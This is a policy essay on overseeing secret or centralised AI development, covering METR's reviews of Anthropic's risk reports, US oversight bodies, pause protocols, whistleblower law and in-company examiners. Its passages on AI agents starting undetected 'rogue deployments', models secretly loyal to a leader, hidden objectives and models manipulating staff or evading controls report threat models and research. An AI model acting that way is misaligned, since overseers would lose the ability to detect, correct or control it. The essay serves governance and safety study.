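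Knowing that the figure was "roughly two" rather than "less than two" could not help a rival build a better model, but it mattered to people judging Anthropic's safety. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could compare the two versions only because Anthropic had shown it the private one.

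An earlier review supports Bostrom's suspicion that developers judge their own safety too kindly. In May, METR (2026) judged that the corresponding part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the company had relied on a staff survey whose sample size and questions were too weak to show much about overall risk. METR needed to read the argument and the survey to find these problems, but a thief could not learn how to train a model from either.

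It is too early to know whether the November report made other developers hurry. Mowshowitz writes that it led many people to expect faster progress, and some of them presumably work for Anthropic's rivals. But the companies had been saying similar things in public for months, so competitors may have learned less from the report than everyone else did.

METR has also tried a wider version of this arrangement. For a report earlier in 2026, it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information about how the companies used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing. The public learned of the danger without METR publishing the models' weights. This works only while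 the companies agree to give METR access, and outsiders who doubt its findings cannot check the private evidence.

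## Overseeing research that the public cannot see

A secret government site would need overseers whom its managers had no right to refuse, because the people who normally catch an institution's mistakes would not be able to see its work. AI companies, by contrast, can refuse to work with METR.

Journalists publish complaints that managers would rather ignore. Customers notice faults, as a private company did when the Army sent it live anthrax. Outside scientists repeat the work and find errors. Courts can force an institution to hand over documents, but American judges usually defer when the government says a document is secret. In 1948 an Air Force bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilian engineers sued. The government refused to show the accident report even to the trial judge, and in 1953 the Supreme Court ruled in its favour. The report,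 which became public decades later, described poor maintenance of the aircraft and revealed little or nothing about the equipment.

### The existing overseers

Several bodies already watch secret American programmes on the public's behalf.

| Overseer | Who has access | What they may see | Whom they may tell | Can they stop the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional intelligence committees | Elected members and cleared staff | What agencies report, and what the committees demand | Each other, and the public in general terms | Only by cutting money or changing the law |
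| Inspectors general | Cleared investigators inside each agency | Nearly all of the agency's records | The agency's head and Congress | No |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | Five members and their engineers | The Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites | The energy secretary, Congress and, on unclassified matters, the public | No, but the secretary must answer |
| JASON | A few dozen cleared academic scientists | What the agency paying for a study shows them | That agency, which may allow publication | No |

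Congress set up its two intelligence committees in 1976 and 1977, after investigations exposed illegal spying on Americans. The law requires the president to keep them "fully and currently informed", but for the most sensitive covert operations the president may tell only eight congressional leaders. An AI project under the Energy Department might not count as intelligence work, and other committees would then be mainly responsible for overseeing it.

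These committees failed badly after September 2001, when the NSA began collecting Americans' communications without warrants. The White House told only a handful of members and did not let them consult their staff. In July 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, told Vice President Dick Cheney in a handwritten letter that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not evaluate the programme alone. He kept a sealed copy as proof that he had objected. The public learned about the programme from the New York Times in December 2005. A senator told in a similar briefing that a model had "passed its evaluations" would likewise be unable to judge that claim without an expert who could say what the evaluations had left out.

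Inspectors general have such experts, or can hire them. In 2016 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the NSA had only partly tightened its security after Snowden. But inspectors general mostly investigate things that have already happened, and their independence has limits. The defence secretary can block an inquiry by the Pentagon's inspector general on national security grounds, though he has to tell Congress. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at once. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

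The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is probably the best model for overseeing a dangerous AI site. Congress created it in 1988 because the Energy Department had been judging the safety of its own weapons plants. In October 2009 the board warned that a fire after an earthquake at Los Alamos's plutonium building could expose people outside the site to more than 100 times the department's guideline dose of radiation. The department accepted the warning, and the laboratory then removed flammable material, limited the amount of plutonium on the main floor and began strengthening the building.

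The board achieved this with engineers who understood the hazard, a right of entry, and permission to publish its recommendations, which the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject. It had no power to close the building. Its influence depends on access, and in 2018 the department issued an order restricting what the board could see and whom it could talk to. Congress had to amend the law in response.

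JASON, which has advised the government since 1960, shows that leading academics will do classified work part-time. Its weakness is that it answers the questions its sponsors pay for. The Pentagon abruptly ended its main contract with the group in 2019, and another agency had to step in. Eminent scientists can also misjudge fields outside their own. In a 2017 study of AI for the Pentagon, JASON wrote that AGI had visibility out of proportion to its size and success. That view was common at the time, but relying on it would have left the government poorly prepared for the following decade.

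### Seven features for a centralised project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes an overseer that can say no. The paper takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development. It asks how to make such a project less dangerous, and suggests seven features:

1. Information escalation: staff must report dangerous capabilities quickly, and have protected ways to dissent.
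2. Pause protocols: both junior staff and leaders can stop a training run.
3. Board oversight: technical experts have legal authority to approve or reject major decisions.
4. Audit and risk monitoring: an internal audit team checks how the project manages risk, and a separate team estimates the probability of catastrophe.
5. A geopolitics division: specialists follow rivals' progress and prepare for crises such as stolen weights, military threats or an internal power grab.
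6. A verification project: engineers develop ways to check compliance with a future treaty, perhaps through controls built into chips.
7. An automated research plan: the board limits what AI researchers may do, and human oversight increases as they speed up the work.

The features draw on interviews with specialists in AI safety and governance. The interviews were semi-structured, meaning the researcher started from prepared topics and followed up on whatever seemed useful. Such interviews are good for collecting ideas and objections, but they cannot show that a feature works, because nobody has run a centralised AGI project. Specialists in AI safety also probably worry more about catastrophe than the officials who would have to accept these rules. The paper's stronger evidence comes from other industries and agencies.

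The US government has had a system called CRITIC since 1959 for sending urgent warnings to the president and other top officials. In its first year it cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a similar warning system for dangerous AI capabilities, possibly run by the NSA, with regular drills.

Staff would also report routinely, perhaps every quarter, and whenever the project increased its effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) by a set factor. The choice of factor matters a good deal. When the paper appeared, OpenAI's policy called for new tests at every twofold increase, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. A 64-fold increase would therefore trigger six rounds of tests under OpenAI's policy, three under Anthropic's and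 two under Google DeepMind's.

For less urgent disagreements, the paper recommends copying the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel, ideally from outside the dissenter's chain of command, reviews technical objections. Someone else can argue the case to keep the dissenter anonymous. The panel must try to resolve the dispute, whereas some agencies' dissent channels only pass the complaint upwards.

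The boldest proposal would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run, much as any worker can stop a Toyota production line by pulling a cord. One designated colleague would carry out the order and would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The person who asked for the halt would have to justify it within about an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, up to the board.

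Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that the power to stop a run invites sabotage, but a saboteur could do more damage by other means. False alarms might cause fairly little delay. If 1,000 people each stopped a run by mistake once every 20 years, the project would have about 50 false alarms a year. At an hour each, it would lose roughly two days a year, plus the time to restart.

The board would also vote before training began, after the main stage of training, before anyone used the model internally, and before the model received wider permissions. At each point the technical teams would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that going further is acceptably safe. A supermajority of the board would have to agree. According to the paper, nobody can yet make a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so pauses are likely.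 A government that had founded the project to beat China would find these pauses hard to accept.

The plan's main weakness is that the overseers would be too close to the project. Reports of dangerous capabilities would go to the board, selected officials in the executive branch and two internal teams. Congress would give the board its legal authority but would not receive the reports. If a president could dismiss the board's members at will, the board would keep its veto only as long as the president allowed it. Sending the same reports to a congressional committee with its own technical staff would be an easy improvement.

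### Whistleblowing about classified work

An employee who thinks the overseers are being misled can lawfully tell only people authorised to hear the secret. Under a 1998 law, staff and contractors of intelligence agencies can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. Employees can also go to the committees directly, but they must first tell the inspector general and follow the agency head's instructions for contacting the committees securely.

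This gives a lot of control to the person most likely to be embarrassed. In 2019 an inspector general judged a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine to be credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence, on the Justice Department's advice, did not pass it on by the deadline. The committees learned that the complaint existed because the inspector general told them.

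Legal protection against retaliation would depend on which agency ran the site. Since 2013 the law has protected employees of many government contractors when they report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Hastings-Woodhouse points out that such a danger may be hard to prove for AI because experts disagree so much about it, and cites a proposal to protect anyone with a "reasonable belief" that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. But the 2013 law exempts intelligence agencies, so a contractor's researcher at an Energy Department laboratory could be protected while one doing the same work for the NSA would not be. Intelligence staff have separate rules against retaliation, but these rely mainly on reviews inside the government, and courts rarely second-guess a decision to withdraw a clearance. It is also unclear whether the law protects people who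 use an official dissent channel.

Nobody may take classified information to the press, and American courts have not let defendants argue that a leak served the public interest. Thomas Drake, an NSA official, cooperated with a Pentagon inquiry into a wasteful surveillance programme and later talked to a newspaper reporter. In 2010 prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act. The case collapsed the next year and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, but he had already lost his career. An AI researcher who knew of his case might well decide to keep quiet.

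The main federal bill on AI whistleblowers, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, deals with companies. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced it in May 2025. It would protect people who report security weaknesses or serious dangers to the authorities, Congress or their managers, and would stop employers from using contracts to waive that protection. It had apparently not passed by September 2026. That month, ARI (2026), an advocacy group, and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders that whistleblower protections "deserve Congress's attention", but left them out of their minimum demands, which included binding government standards and mandatory independent audits.

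California acted sooner with its frontier AI law, SB 53, which protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. These protections would help little at a secret federal site, because a state cannot authorise anyone to reveal classified information, and state law often does not apply on federal land. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect the way California implements the law to affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists whistleblower protection, independent verification and the power to stop dangerous work among ten gaps in the country's approach to AI.

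### Leaders who use the AI to take power

Whistleblowers are also a defence against a project's own leaders. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a very small group seize or keep power. Coup leaders have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems could do those jobs, coup leaders would no longer need the people who might refuse.

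Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers. First, a head of state might openly order military AI systems that obey one person. Second, someone inside a project might make its models secretly loyal to that person, and models that build their successors could pass the loyalty on. Third, a few people might have sole access to abilities in hacking, strategy or weapons design that nobody else could match. An elected leader could use any of these to cripple opponents and stay in office without sending tanks into the streets.

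A secret centralised project would make the third danger much more likely, because exclusive access is part of its purpose. Few outsiders would be able to look for hidden loyalties, either. Forethought's paper on centralisation reaches a similar conclusion about merging developers.

One proposed check is to divide authority over how people use the models. For example, the project's director could approve ordinary research alone, but any use against people inside the country would also require a judge's consent and notice to Congress. The strength of this check depends on how independent the people who must consent are, so requiring consent from three officials instead of one adds little if the same president can dismiss all three.

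Another check is to record every instruction that leaders give the models, including orders to retrain them, in a log that nobody in the project can alter. Cleared auditors could then search it for requests to evade the law or conceal something. A leader could avoid the log by running a copy of the model on another machine, so this check depends on the same controls that prevent theft. The draft SL5 standard's rules on signed code and double approval would make a secret copy much harder to run if the second approver worked for someone else.

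Testing for hidden loyalties is the least mature of the three checks, but there is some evidence about what it requires. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what it was. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could question the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed. An inspector who only sends questions to a secret project's model might therefore miss a carefully hidden loyalty. Even the successful teams had the advantage of knowing there was something to find.

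### Examiners inside the companies

The government could also send overseers to the research instead of moving the research to a government site. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes this for the American companies with the most advanced models. The document names no author and has three parts.

The first is a common scale of hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would draw it up together, modelling it on the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the CDC's biosafety levels. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, so it is broader than Executive Order 14409, whose threshold depends on hacking ability alone. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and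 publish them within six months, an ambitious schedule given how little agreement there is on what level of capability is dangerous.

The second part is a team of federal examiners stationed inside each company, as government inspectors are at nuclear power plants and large banks. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models and would review the safeguards during development. They would oversee only national security matters, not content moderation or business decisions.

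The third part covers AI for high-risk military and intelligence work. Such systems would need documented risk assessments and independent tests before use, and contractors would have to disclose known risks and serious incidents. A company that knowingly hid a serious risk or recklessly ignored warnings could face penalties and civil liability for any resulting harm. At present, legal protections meant for makers of conventional weapons can also shield AI suppliers.

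Examiners inside a company would see much more than METR did in its eleven weeks at Anthropic, and the company could not ask them to leave. They would see internal models that never reach customers, and they could notice an incident like OpenAI's long before it became public. But the plan does not specify whether they could halt a training run, or what they could tell the public. The American experience with bank examiners suggests that the power to halt training matters more. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks. They had seen many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them in time.

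The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs purely on trust in institutions, without verifiable evidence. Outside experts could gather some of that evidence instead of federal staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) favours rigorous third-party assessment of the leading companies. Private audit firms may find it easier to recruit than the government does, because they can pay more, but auditors have a reason to be lenient if the company they assess chooses and pays them.

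Hazard levels and examiners could replace a government site for most commercial research. If the highest hazard level required SL5 security, and the examiners could stop work that did not meet that standard, the public would get much of the protection of a government site without the state having to buy data centres or relocate researchers. The companies would also keep some of the openness that helps outsiders find mistakes.

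Examiners could not replace an enclave for experiments that no company wants to run, such as deliberately training a model to resist control. They also would not make it easier to use nuclear secrets in testing, unless they and some of the staff had clearances and a suitable room. Examiners would be just as necessary at a government site. Congress had to create a separate board to watch the Energy Department's weapons plants, even though the government owned them.

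### Publishing part of the work

Official overseers will miss things, however good they are, so a secret site should publish as much as it safely can. Physicists tried delaying publication in 1940 and 1941, when American journals sent papers on nuclear fission to a committee that could ask the authors to wait. Glenn Seaborg and colleagues reported the discovery of plutonium to a journal in early 1941. It printed their papers in 1946 with the original dates, so they still got the credit. An AI site could offer its researchers the same arrangement, which would remove one of the main reasons to refuse a job there. But delay can also reveal that secret work is under way, as it did when the disappearance of fission papers alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov to the American research.

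The length of the delay should depend on the information. Records with lasting historical value normally stay classified for up to 25 years, which is far too long for AI. If better methods keep halving the computing needed for a given result every eight months, the field as a whole will need only an eighth as much after two years. A serious rival would probably learn little from a two-year-old training method. But other developers should learn the cause of an accident within days.

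A summary can sometimes give the public the information it needs without revealing the details. In 2006 JASON reviewed classified research on how the plutonium in nuclear weapons ages. In a short public summary, it reported that most of the plutonium cores would last at least 100 years, compared with earlier official estimates of 45 to 60. This helped members of Congress who were questioning the need for new warheads, without revealing how to build one. A site could similarly publish how often its staff had halted a run, how many safety cases the board had rejected, and whether any model had tried to evade its controls.

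Editors who cut a sensitive passage from a published document can draw attention to it. In August 1945 the US government published the Smyth report, a general account of the science behind the atomic bomb. A later edition left out a remark that a reactor's waste products can suppress the reaction. The Soviet translation included the remark, so the translators had evidently compared the two editions and learned from the deletion that it was important.

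Sharing safety findings while withholding methods is the most useful form of partial publication, but the two cannot always be separated. A site could report that a certain kind of training makes models hide their mistakes, and describe a test for this, without revealing the rest of its training methods. Separation is harder for a technique like reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to teach a model how to behave. Researchers developed it partly for safety, but it also turned language models into commercially successful chatbots. A reviewer who asked only whether a finding concerned safety would have released it.

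The site's managers have too much interest in secrecy to decide alone what to withhold. American rules forbid officials to classify information to conceal an error or avoid embarrassment, but the officials who decide are often the ones who made the error. An appeals panel with members from several agencies can overrule them, and it has released at least part of the material in most cases it has decided. A similar panel for an AI site could include outside scientists with clearances and have a deadline of perhaps 60 days to review each safety finding. The finding would then become public unless the panel had voted to withhold it.
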